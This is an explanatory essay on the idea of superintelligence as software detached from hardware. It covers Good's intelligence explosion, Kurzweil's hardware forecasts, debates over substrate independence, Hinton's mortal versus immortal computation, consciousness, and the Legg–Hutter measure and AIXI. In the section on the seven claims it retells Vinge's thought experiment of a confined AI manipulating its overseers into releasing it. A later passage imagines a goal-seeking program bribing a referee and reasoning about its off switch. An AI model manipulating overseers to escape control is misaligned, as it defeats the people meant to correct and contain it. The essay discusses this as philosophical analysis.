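# Superintelligence as pure software: the idea of intelligence detached from matter, and its critics

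## Where the idea came from, and the seven claims it combines

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. The definition doesn't specify what the intellect is made of, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers both biological and artificial versions. But most people who write about the subject have a computer program in mind. They treat the program as the intelligence and the hardware as its *substrate*, the physical material a mind or program runs on, such as neurons or silicon chips. This idea comes up most often in arguments about the technological singularity, a supposed point after which machine intelligence drives change too fast for people to predict or control.

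In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview on the website of the management writer Tom Peters, the inventor Ray Kurzweil recalls that it took years to teach one set of computers to understand human speech, by correcting their errors as one would a child's. The next computer needed no lessons, because anyone could load the finished program onto it. The idea of superintelligence as pure software extends this to an imagined program that out-thinks every living scientist and can also write programs. Someone copies it overnight onto ten thousand machines, and the copies write a better version of themselves and load that. They have no bodies and run no laboratory. They work out new physics and new medicines by thinking, and they reach the rest of the world through the internet. Getting from the speech program to this one takes several separate beliefs.

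### From Turing to Bostrom

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. The interrogator cannot see, touch or hear the players, so the judgment cannot depend on skin or voice. Turing thought the game had the advantage of drawing "a fairly sharp line" between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. He saw no more reason to penalize a machine for failing in a beauty competition than a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

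He then argued that the choice of machine hardly matters either. With enough storage and the right program, a digital computer can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states according to a fixed table. Nobody needs to design a new machine for each job, and all digital computers are in a sense equivalent. The nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage had planned a computer made of wheels and cards, with no electricity, so Turing concluded that electricity, which brains and modern computers both use, cannot be of theoretical importance. But he qualified the equivalence with the phrase "considerations of speed apart". He estimated that Babbage's engine would have run about 100 times slower than the computer at Manchester, which was itself slow. The equivalence therefore covers what a machine can compute given enough time and storage, but not whether it will finish while the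 answer is still useful. Much of the later dispute is about this qualification.

Turing did not take a firm position on whether an intelligent machine needs a body. He proposed to build a simple "child machine" and educate it, and he was not much worried that it would lack legs or eyes, since Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had been educated. But at the end of the paper he also considered buying a machine the best sense organs available and teaching it English by pointing at things. He did not know whether to start with that or with an abstract activity like chess, and thought people should try both.

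The British statistician Irving John Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, supplied the argument on which later writers built. It is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
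4. Those machines could do the same in turn, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion": a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that each generation arrives faster or is much stronger than the last.

The third step follows from the first two. The fourth also assumes that the designers' ability grows at least as fast as the difficulty of designing the next machine, and Good gives no argument for that. He thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He also thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

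Good was also concerned with hardware, which readers who know only that argument may not realize. Most of his paper is about communication, meaning and how the brain recalls things, but the few pages on building the machine discuss equipment and its cost. He priced artificial neurons at ten dollars each and the simulation of a whole human being's neurons at perhaps a hundred billion dollars. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at once, and suggested connecting them by tiny radio transmitters. In response to a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job, he wrote that the machine could still improve itself out of all recognition "by acquiring new equipment". This kind of self-improvement requires new hardware, unlike that of a program rewriting itself on the computer it already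 has.

The loop is the part of Good's argument that lasted. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes a fictional team whose AI lags far behind people in many areas, such as social skills, but is extraordinary at one task, programming AI systems. The team chose that task because Good's argument had convinced them.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated from the growth in computer speed and expected enough computing power for human-level intelligence to be available before 2010. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge relied largely on the same hardware trend in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he wrote that he would be surprised if minds greater than human ones arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He used the word "singularity" specifically for their arrival. John von Neumann had used it in the 1950s for the point towards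 which accelerating technical progress seemed to lead.

Vinge also reports on a 1992 workshop about building a thinking machine. The participants generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological substrates and that algorithms are central to minds, but they disagreed about how much computing a brain does. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. The majority agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the computers of the day might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that the singularity might never come if this was right.

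The best-known forecast is Kurzweil's, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which sets the date at 2045. Its method is arithmetic on hardware. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructs the steps:

- In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world spends about $10¹² a year on computing. That is a billion purchases of $1,000, so each year adds at least 10²⁶ calculations per second.
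- All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second. (Kurzweil allows 10¹⁶ for one brain.)
- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone buys 10²⁶, and one year's new computers have a billion times the capacity of all human brains today. Kurzweil calls this the singularity.

Every quantity here is a price, a budget or the capacity of a physical device. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil estimated that computation per dollar had grown a billionfold since his student days, and he expected the same gain again within 25 years. So the forecast that did most to make the singularity famous depends on physical hardware. Kurzweil does say that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient", and he expects the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, with the help of scanners that are also improving exponentially. AI Impacts objects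 that he never puts the software and the hardware on one timetable, so nothing in the calculation guarantees that the software will be ready when the hardware is. It is also unclear why the threshold should be a billion times human capacity, when matching human capacity in the early 2030s already sounds disruptive.

Bostrom shifted the discussion from when machines would surpass human intelligence to the power they would then have. In the preface, he argues that humans dominate the Earth because their brains are somewhat cleverer than those of other animals, and that physical strength has little to do with it. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. If machines became more intelligent than people, the fate of people might likewise depend on the machines.

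### The seven claims

The picture of the self-copying, self-improving program combines at least seven claims:

1. The same intelligence can run on different materials.
2. Intelligence belongs to a program, and one can describe it without naming the machine that runs it.
3. Intelligence needs no body.
4. Hardware and energy set no ceiling near the human level.
5. Software can improve itself greatly without new hardware.
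6. Reasoning can largely replace experiment.
7. A mind without a body can still act powerfully on the world.

These claims are independent, though people often accept or reject them together. Someone who thinks silicon could do everything neurons do, perhaps because they are a functionalist, who holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role regardless of its material, accepts the first claim. They can still deny the fifth by arguing that AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a program with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of improvements to find. Good held something close to this combination. He thought that artificial neurons would be enough and that the machine would get better by acquiring more equipment. One could also consistently hold the opposite combination, believing that human thought needs living tissue but that a quite different sort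 of program could go on improving itself for a long time on the chips it has.

The third and seventh claims are especially easy to confuse. The third is that an intelligence can think without a body, and the seventh is that it can get things done without one. A brilliant program on a disconnected computer in a locked room might satisfy the third but not the seventh.

The first claim has the widest support. Turing, Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil all rely on it, and Kurzweil even imagines recreating a particular person's brain in "a more capable computing substrate". The second claim is most clearly Turing's. It is harder to find in Good, who thought that memory and meaning would both need a physical embodiment in the machine and spent pages on what form that might take.

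The third claim has less support than its reputation suggests. Turing leaned towards it but hedged. Good wanted the artificial network to be well connected to its senses and its means of movement, and thought a machine that was "somewhat of a robot" would be easier to educate because a robot's activities are concrete. Moravec built robots. Bodies feature heavily in the future Kurzweil describes, where tiny machines travel in the bloodstream and people merge with their technology. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defend the possibility of an intelligence explosion but expressly decline to assume that early AIs will be easy to disembody.

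Kurzweil holds the fourth claim most firmly. He calculates that a cubic inch of carbon nanotube circuitry would be about a hundred million times more powerful than a human brain, and that 0.03 percent of the sunlight falling on the Earth would meet the world's energy needs in 2030. This is an argument about matter, because it holds that there is no ceiling nearby on the grounds that physics leaves a lot of room. Bostrom makes a similar argument about speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second.

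The fifth claim, that self-improvement would go a long way even if the stock of chips stayed the same, is easy to read into Good's argument when a retelling leaves out the equipment. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write that machines become smart enough to make themselves smarter, then spot further opportunities for improvement and quickly leave human intelligence far behind. That summary does not mention new hardware, so a reader may well picture a program rewriting itself. But it is weaker than the fifth claim, because it also allows for machines that make themselves smarter by designing better chips. Turing had a modest version of the idea in 1950, when he predicted that machines would soon observe the results of their own behaviour and modify their own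 programs to achieve a purpose more effectively.

Hardly anyone states the sixth claim outright. Vinge comes closest in these texts, with an analogy. He argues that natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world, whereas people can work through "what if" questions in their heads, often thousands of times faster, and that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people have left the animals. The analogy supports the idea that thinking can replace a lot of trial and error, but it doesn't explain where the facts used in the simulations come from. Turing and Good expected to reach intelligent machines by experiment, building one, seeing how well it learned and then trying another.

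Vinge and Bostrom both defend the seventh claim. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being shut in a house with only a limited data link to masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. He argues that over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to release. This escape requires no physical strength, but it does require the masters to read the advice and act on it.

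None of Turing, Good, Vinge and Kurzweil defends all seven claims, and few people since have. Critics who call the idea a myth may therefore have a good objection to one claim that doesn't affect the other six.

### Intelligence and consciousness

None of the seven claims is about feelings. In this debate, *intelligence* means a system's ability to do things such as solve problems, make plans and design things, while *consciousness* means that the system feels something as it does them. People have both, so the two are easy to confuse.

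In a 1949 lecture, Professor Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto out of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on the strictest version of this standard, nobody could know that another person thinks without being that person. He granted that consciousness is somewhat mysterious, but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before asking how well a machine could play the imitation game. Muehlhauser and Salamon likewise write, about the intelligence explosion, that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences. They give chess programs as a small example of goal-directed behaviour that can be explained without inner experience. An argument that computers cannot feel is therefore an objection to superintelligence as pure software only when combined with an argument that some kinds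 of problem-solving require feeling.

What a system is made of could matter more for consciousness than for intelligence. Good wondered whether an ultraintelligent machine could feel pain, "especially if it contains chemical artificial neurons", and whether it would be right to dismantle an obsolete one. Someone who suspects that consciousness depends on the material can consistently believe that a silicon copy of a person would be as clever as the original but feel nothing.

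## Can the same intelligence run on different materials?

The most widely shared belief behind superintelligence as pure software is *substrate independence*, the thesis that thinking does not depend on any particular kind of physical material. Its defenders state it differently. In a 2003 paper on whether people live in a computer simulation, Nick Bostrom applied it to mental states, including conscious ones. On his version, a system that carries out the right computations has the corresponding mental states, whether it is made of neurons or silicon processors. Tegmark starts from the equivalence of digital computers, described by Turing, which means that a computation doesn't depend on the material it runs on. He takes intelligence to be a matter of computation, so it doesn't depend on the material either. Both think that a mind needs matter but that most details of the matter make no difference.

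Philosophers of computing often call the thesis "medium independence". As Williams recounts in *Two senses of medium independence*, the philosopher John Haugeland explained the term in 1985 using chess. Two players in opposite penthouses could play real chess with thirty-two radio-controlled helicopters on sixty-four rooftops, because only the positions and the rules matter. Football is different because a longer or narrower field changes the game. Much of the dispute about substrate independence is over whether thinking is more like chess or football.

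Functionalism defines a mental state by its role, so it implies substrate independence only if other materials can play that role. A functionalist could define pain by its role and then discover that only living cells can fully play it.

### Three arguments for substrate independence

The argument from the universality of computation is the one Tegmark relies on:

1. Thinking is a kind of computation.
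2. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can carry out any computation.
3. Engineers can build universal computers from many materials.
4. So many materials can support thinking.

The second premise has strong support. In the 1930s Alonzo Church, Kurt Gödel and Turing each gave a mathematical definition of what a step-by-step method can calculate, and the three definitions turned out to be equivalent. The first premise is a claim about brains, and neuroscience could still overturn it. Even if it is true, the conclusion holds only with Turing's proviso about speed, because a mind too slow to react to events is equivalent to a quick one only in theory. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta points out in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026) that nobody could build a Babbage machine big and fast enough to run Microsoft Word.

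Multiple realization, an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam developed in the 1960s, starts from animals:

1. An octopus and a person can be in the same kind of mental state, such as pain.
2. Their brains are organized very differently.
3. So that kind of mental state is not identical with any one kind of brain state.
4. So a system with no brain at all might be in it too.

Putnam suggested that a single formal description of a mind might fit a human brain, an artificial system and some creature nobody has met yet. But octopus and human brains both consist of living nerve cells. Comparing them shows that thinking tolerates different arrangements of nerve cells, but it provides little evidence about silicon. Chirimuuta reports a distinction from the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini between having many possible designs and being able to use any material. There are many ways to build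 a mousetrap, but every one has to hold a mouse, which limits what it can be made of.

The argument from gradual replacement, which the philosopher David Chalmers has developed most fully, tries to cross that gap one neuron at a time:

1. A neuron affects the rest of the brain only through what it sends out in response to what it takes in.
2. A chip could send out the same things in response to the same things, at the same speed.
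3. So a surgeon could swap the neuron for the chip, and the rest of the brain would carry on as before.
4. If the surgeon repeats this for every neuron, the result is a silicon brain whose owner behaves exactly as before.

Chalmers also uses the story to argue about consciousness, since the owner would keep reporting feelings throughout. The fourth step is enough for the argument about intelligence, because a system that behaves exactly like the original in every situation can solve every problem the original could.

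The second premise is the doubtful one. Neurons release and detect chemicals as well as sending and receiving electrical pulses, and Chirimuuta cites work by the philosopher Rosa Cao on how many of these chemical interactions seem to matter for thought. Each neuron has many chemical sensors, and the original chemistry may be the only efficient way to reproduce what they do. A chip that replaced one neuron among living neighbours would have to produce and detect the same chemicals. Replacing a large region all at once would be easier, because only the region's boundary would have to handle chemicals and its inside could work in any way that gave the right results. But somebody would still have to know what the right results were. The thought experiment assumes that this knowledge exists and that the parts fit, so it can show that a silicon brain is conceivable, but not that anyone could build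 one in practice.

### The argument from energy

The philosopher Paul Thagard, whose 2022 work Chirimuuta names as a forerunner of her own, attacks substrate independence on grounds of cost. He reasons in four steps:

1. Every real system that processes information depends on energy.
2. Energy, in turn, depends on the material that a system consists of.
3. So information processing depends on the material.
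4. So substrate independence is false.

Thagard admits that this is not a strict deduction, because "depends on" may not be transitive. A loaf of bread depends on the heat of the oven, and the heat depends on gas or electricity, but the loaf can come out the same either way. So he offers evidence that in brains and computers, a change in the material does cause important changes in the processing. Brains get their energy from glucose, and human ancestors could grow larger ones only once they had the food to run them. Two computers can calculate the same thing but differ enormously in how long they take and how much power they use.

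This is good evidence for the third step. The material does affect how much thinking a system can do, and how fast. But the fourth step follows only if substrate independence means that all materials are about equally good, which hardly any of its defenders believe. Thagard's conclusion is more limited than his fourth step. He holds that substrate independence fails in some important real cases, and that nobody should assume a human thought process will transfer to a computer. He does not conclude that AI is impossible, and he accepts that engineers may achieve it by methods that ignore how people think.

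### Practical medium independence

Chirimuuta turns the point about cost into a definition. In her terms, what a system does is *practically medium independent* if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. There is a formal description of the system that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material.
2. The description is rich enough to account for everything the system is known to be able to do.

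Living cells and silicon count as fundamentally different materials, but two metals do not. "Feasibly" means with resources that people can reasonably expect to have, not with imagined future technologies. Of the things a brain does, she counts only its cognitive abilities, not jobs such as maintaining cell membranes.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. A description of every molecule in a brain would account for everything the brain can do, but no computer could run it. An artificial neural network runs on ordinary chips, but it imitates only the brain's electrical signals, and those roughly at best, so it reproduces only some of the brain's abilities. In her view, laptops meet both conditions. Engineers could probably build a machine from quite different chemicals that did a laptop's work, though building it would be unpleasant and the machine would be somewhat less efficient.

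She thinks the brain fails this test, and her evidence is largely chemical. A *spike*, the electrical pulse that travels along a neuron, typically ends in the release of a chemical at a synapse, the junction with the next cell. The chemical's effect there depends on details like the shapes of particular proteins. Much of the brain's signalling involves no spikes at all, because local chemical reactions use less energy, and the brain saves spikes for messages that have to travel far and arrive on time. Researchers simulate these reactions on computers, but the simulations take so much computing that she thinks it isn't feasible to scale them up to one neural circuit, let alone a brain.

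Her other argument is about why evolution would produce a brain like this. Suppose a person sends signals with a forearm. In a digital code the arm is either up or down, which gives one bit. If the receiver can tell sixteen angles apart, the same arm gives four bits, but the receiver will sometimes misread an angle. A code that depends on how this arm moves will also be hard to transfer to a candle or a flag. Analogue computers exploit their materials in this way, while digital ones give up some efficiency for reliability.

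An earlier piece, *The case against medium independence* (Chirimuuta, 2024), makes the same argument by imagining a flock of sheep whose positions on a hillside carry messages. One could build paths with electric fences so that the sheep can stand only where the code allows. Any object that fits on the paths could then replace the sheep, but the fences and electricity take resources. Or one could let the sheep roam and slowly work out a code that suits how they already move. This takes fewer resources and conveys more, but the code would fail with goats, because they move differently. A digital computer is like the fenced hillside. Its designers force each voltage into one of two ranges and spend more resources, on fans for instance, to stop temperature and other factors from interfering. Chirimuuta argues that evolution could not spare the resources for such controls. Nervous systems already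 need a lot of resources, so natural selection favoured those that used whatever properties their cells already had. She concludes that a system that uses nearly all the properties of its material will not work in a very different one.

The difference in power use is large. She quotes neuroscientists who put the brain at about 17 watts and a large computing cluster at about 2 megawatts. That is a ratio of roughly 120,000 to 1, or about five orders of magnitude, although the passage she quotes gives "up to six". The comparison is imperfect because a cluster can serve many people at once and doesn't do everything a brain does.

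The weakest part of her case seems to be the step from what was impractical for evolution to what is impractical for people. An animal whose brain used a hundred times more power would starve, but many companies run machines that use a hundred thousand times more power than a brain. So a copy of a brain could be hugely wasteful by nature's standards and still be feasible by her definition. Its feasibility depends on how wasteful it would be, and she says the estimates remain to be made. Nobody has worked out what it would take to simulate a circuit's chemical signalling along with its electrical signalling, so it isn't clear whether the obstacle is next decade's electricity supply or something on a cosmic scale. It also isn't clear how much of the chemistry a copy would need. In a footnote she cites a 2018 study in which an extremely simplified model of part of the visual cortex did surprisingly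 well against a more detailed one.

The philosopher Zoe Drayson raised a different objection to this line of argument in *Defending the medium-independence of computation* (2025). As Chirimuuta reports it, Drayson grants that the physical properties of neural tissue affect how the brain processes information. But she argues that to compute is to implement a formal system, and a formal system doesn't specify any material. The rules of chess, for example, would be the same if the pieces were helicopters that needed fuel. Computation in neurons is therefore just as medium independent as computation in electronics.

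Chirimuuta replies that people invented digital computers to implement formal systems, whereas brains evolved without any such purpose. Neuroscientists' computational models of the brain are abstract because they leave out details, as a map leaves out trees. This is no evidence that the brain itself implements a piece of mathematics. She accuses others of confusing these two senses of "abstract", which Williams also distinguishes. Even if the brain did implement a formal system, nobody could make use of that fact if running the system in another material took a data centre the size of Asia.

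The two philosophers don't flatly contradict each other, because Drayson describes what computation is and Chirimuuta asks what people could build. Forecasts about superintelligence depend on the second question. The facts about the brain are also still in dispute. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026), a conference abstract, argues that nobody has shown that neurotransmitters don't carry computations. If some of them do, then either part of the brain's cognitive work isn't computation, or the brain doesn't compute in the sense that existing mathematical theories define, or some computation depends on its medium after all. Which of these is true matters a great deal to philosophers of mind, but all three are compatible with a silicon machine that reasons better than people do.

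### Matching a brain without copying it

The claim that the same intelligence can run on different materials can mean two things. One is that a silicon copy of a particular person's brain could do what that person's neurons do, which uploading a human mind to a computer would require. The other is that a silicon system could match or exceed human abilities without copying a brain, which is all that superintelligence as pure software requires.

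Chirimuuta argues mostly against copying human intelligence. She concludes that human-like artificial general intelligence on digital hardware is not feasible. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a single system with the full range of human intellectual abilities. By "human-like" she means a system that has all of these abilities together, including consciousness and understanding, and gets them by approximating the brain's own methods. She expressly leaves open that neural networks have, or will have, "an alien form of information processing" that deserves to be called intelligence. Being alien in this way would not make a superintelligence less powerful.

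The brain proves that matter can think at a human level. Copying it into silicon would prove that silicon can too, however badly other methods went. If that copying is infeasible, people who expect superintelligence lose this proof. Kurzweil counted on something like this when he expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. Without a copy, the only way to find out what silicon can do is to build systems and test them. AI developers have been doing this for years, and their systems have become very capable without simulating any neurotransmitters.

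In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that engineers could reach human-level intelligence only by emulating the brain in software, and that the brain is a complex system, which nobody can model mathematically well enough to predict. If so, both AGI and the singularity are impossible. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist William Rapaport replies that they confuse what is provably impossible with what is impossible using known mathematics. Mathematicians have proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith claim an impossibility of that sort but offer no such proof. They support only the claim that *known* mathematics is inadequate, and for the claim that future mathematics will be too, they cite the opinions of physicists such as Richard Feynman.

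Rapaport also rejects the premise that only an emulation would do. People get by with partial and often mistaken models of the world, so an AI shouldn't need a perfect one. It also doesn't have to reproduce a human brain to fall within the range of human ability. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. This seems right, and later developments have weakened one of their own examples. They held that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. Language models now converse on almost any subject. They make mistakes, as people do, but their developers did not need a predictive model of the human brain to build them.

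### What separable software buys

Chirimuuta describes separating software from hardware as resource-intensive. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton agrees, but he thinks the separation gives machines an advantage that brains can't have. In the abstract for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), he describes two ways to build a machine that learns.

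One option is to give up the separation between software and hardware. An analogue device could run on very little power by exploiting the quirks of its own circuits. Hinton calls such computation *mortal* because what the device learns is fitted to those quirks and is lost when the hardware fails. A new device can learn from an old one only by imitating its outputs, which Hinton compares to education, a slow and painful process.

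The other way is digital. It takes more energy and very precise manufacturing, but different machines can then run exactly the same computation. Hinton calls digital systems *immortal*, because anyone who has stored what they learned can load it onto new hardware after the old hardware is gone. A neural network stores what it has learned as *weights*, numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units. This allows many copies to learn together:

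1. Engineers load the same weights onto many machines.
2. Each copy studies different data and works out how its weights should change.
3. The machines average these changes, and every copy adopts the result.

After this, every copy has benefited from data it never saw. The method requires exact copies, because averaging a connection's strength across machines makes sense only if that connection does the same job in each of them. No connection in one person's brain corresponds to a particular connection in another's, so people have to put what they know into words. In the abstract for the University of Bristol's 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton estimates that digital systems are "millions of times more efficient" than people at sharing information. He thinks this is one reason large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

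Exact copying depends on the energy that Chirimuuta counts as waste. A digital chip uses power to keep each voltage in its proper range whatever the temperature, so another chip gives the same results.

This also limits what one can infer from evolution. No animal can copy the contents of its brain into another animal, so natural selection could never favor a brain that used more resources but could be copied. Chirimuuta herself says that brains were under no pressure to be programmable from outside or to run on different hardware. That helps to explain why brains use so few resources, but it doesn't show that using so few is the best policy for someone who can make copies. A company that trains a model once can run it on thousands of machines, so it can reasonably spend an amount on training that would be absurd for a single brain.

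Hinton concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge, and may soon be much more intelligent than people. His claim about knowledge is well supported, but his claim about intelligence needs more support, because pooling gives each copy more experience without teaching it to learn more from each example. Chirimuuta notes that neural network models of brain areas learn at very different rates from animals, and attributes the difference to the chemistry the models leave out.

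*Mortal Computation* (2023) leans the other way, cautiously suggesting that for AGI it "may be necessary to consider" mortal computation, which can't be separated from the hardware it runs on. If AGI did require this, superintelligence would differ from the usual picture, because each machine would have to learn for itself or from a teacher, and nobody could quickly turn one brilliant machine into ten thousand. But the AI systems that have come closest to human abilities so far all run on digital chips, which is some evidence that AGI doesn't require mortal computation.

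### Whether consciousness matters

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a version of *biological naturalism*, the view that consciousness depends on the biology of living things. Seth suspects that it is tied to metabolism and to the constant work an organism does to keep itself alive. If he is right, a computer simulating a brain would not feel anything, just as a computer simulating a storm does not get wet. Chirimuuta's evidence fits this view well, since she finds no clear division in the brain between processing information and staying alive.

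Experts disagree widely about whether and when AI could be conscious. *AI and Consciousness* lists Seth among the prominent theorists who think conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all, but it also describes a substantial chance of conscious AI in the near term as a mainstream view among leading experts. If biological naturalism is correct, an upload would not be conscious, which would seriously undermine the hope of surviving death by uploading. It may have no bearing on superintelligence, because Seth's argument is about consciousness, not intelligence.

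People who worry about superintelligence usually answer, as Muehlhauser and Salamon did, that capability is enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this position in "Are you saying machines will become conscious?", an online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. Their best guess is that a superintelligence would not need subjective experience, though they add that nothing in the book depends on this guess. A robot arm works without the blood that a human arm needs. Similarly, consciousness may be part of how people plan and understand themselves, while a machine does these things in another way.

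The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu objects to this answer in The Hinternet. He criticizes AI "enthusiasts", among whom he counts Yudkowsky and Soares despite their pessimism. He says they predict that AI systems will develop malign intentions, but retreat when asked whether machines really have intentions, insisting that it makes no difference. His example is their discussion of the chess program Stockfish, where they leave it to the reader's definition of "want" whether the program wants to win. Smith-Ruiu answers that whether an AI is conscious and whether it wants anything both matter for prediction.

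He is right that the word "want" can obscure a real difference. Saying that Stockfish wants to win lets us predict that it will take an undefended queen. But a person who badly wants to win might also distract the opponent or bribe the referee, and Stockfish will never do either. Anyone who takes "wants" to imply the whole range of human scheming would be wrong about Stockfish.

But consciousness doesn't seem to explain the difference. Stockfish never bribes referees because it represents only the board and searches only chess moves. A program that represented referees, money and its own off switch, and searched for any action that made winning more likely, could find the bribe whether or not it felt anything. To rule this out, Smith-Ruiu would also have to assume that only a conscious being can pursue a goal so flexibly. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that assumption, and their robot arm example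 illustrates why but doesn't prove them right.

If Seth is right that digital machines can never be conscious, the premise that consciousness is needed to pursue goals across unfamiliar situations as people do is testable. A single digital system that clearly pursued goals in this way would refute it. If Seth is wrong, that system might be conscious, so its behaviour would not show whether the premise is true.

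## Can a program be intelligent apart from the machine that runs it?

Even if silicon can support thinking as well as neurons can, it doesn't follow that intelligence belongs to the program, so that one can describe and measure it without naming the machine that runs it. The most exact version of the claim about programs is an equation that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both now at Google DeepMind, set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted a measure that would apply equally to people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, so they didn't tie it to any kind of hardware.

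### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter started from definitions that psychologists and AI researchers had proposed, and condensed them into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To turn this into a number, they used the framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Its intelligence is then

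Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent's policy, the rule that gives its next action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ (mu) is one environment. It gives the probability of each observation and reward, depending on what the agent has done so far.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
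- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to be written for some particular universal computer, which Legg and Hutter call the *reference machine*.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets in the total.
- Σ means "add up the results", and Υ (upsilon) is the final score.

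Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts for 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits for about a millionth, so failing in the simpler one matters about a thousand times as much. The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but most people would think it unintelligent to answer 58.

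*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The writer Kevin Kelly denies that intelligence lies on a single scale.

If intelligence is measured by the reward an agent earns across many tasks, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it is superb only at chess. The measure ignores how an agent works, so a gigantic table of stored answers would count as highly intelligent if it earned enough reward. Even extreme inefficiency doesn't lower an agent's score, so the measure leaves out the same "considerations of speed" that Turing set aside when he called all digital computers equivalent.

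### AIXI, the agent at the top of the scale

In 2000 Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest score. Its name is AIXI, and it chooses each action in four steps:

1. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and discards those that conflict with what it has seen so far.
2. It weights each remaining program by its length, halving the weight for every extra bit.
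3. For every possible plan, it works out the average reward across these programs, using the weights.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, sees what happens and starts again.

Legg and Hutter used AIXI's score to define the upper limit of their scale. AIXI scores highest because it maximizes the same weighted sum that the measure calculates, but some theorems also seemed to support it independently. According to one, AIXI comes to perform as well as possible in any environment where a general agent can do so. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, though he added that it is more a formal definition than an algorithm. No computer can run it, because no program can compute K for every environment.

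*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, still treats this kind of "Universal AI" as the endpoint of machine intelligence and describes it as theoretically well understood. AIXI is a natural ideal for anyone who thinks of superintelligence as pure software, because it is a mathematical function with no body or hardware, and supposedly nothing could outperform it.

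### Why the reference machine matters

A reference machine works like a programming language. An environment that takes 50 bits to describe in one language might take 70 in another. For many purposes this difference hardly matters, because any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so switching machines lengthens a description by at most the length of the translator. If a system only has to predict a sequence, switching raises the limit on how many errors it can make by at most a fixed amount. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that the choice of machine affects predictions only for short sequences, and that one can lengthen a sequence by putting existing scientific knowledge in front of it.

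Legg and Hutter knew that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor as long as both machines were simple. Eight years later, Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the effect can be drastic.

The difficulty arises because AIXI acts, and an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If it starts out convinced that opening a certain door would be fatal, it will never open the door, so it will never find out that it was wrong. A weather forecaster, by contrast, sees tomorrow's weather whatever the forecast was, and can learn from a mistake.

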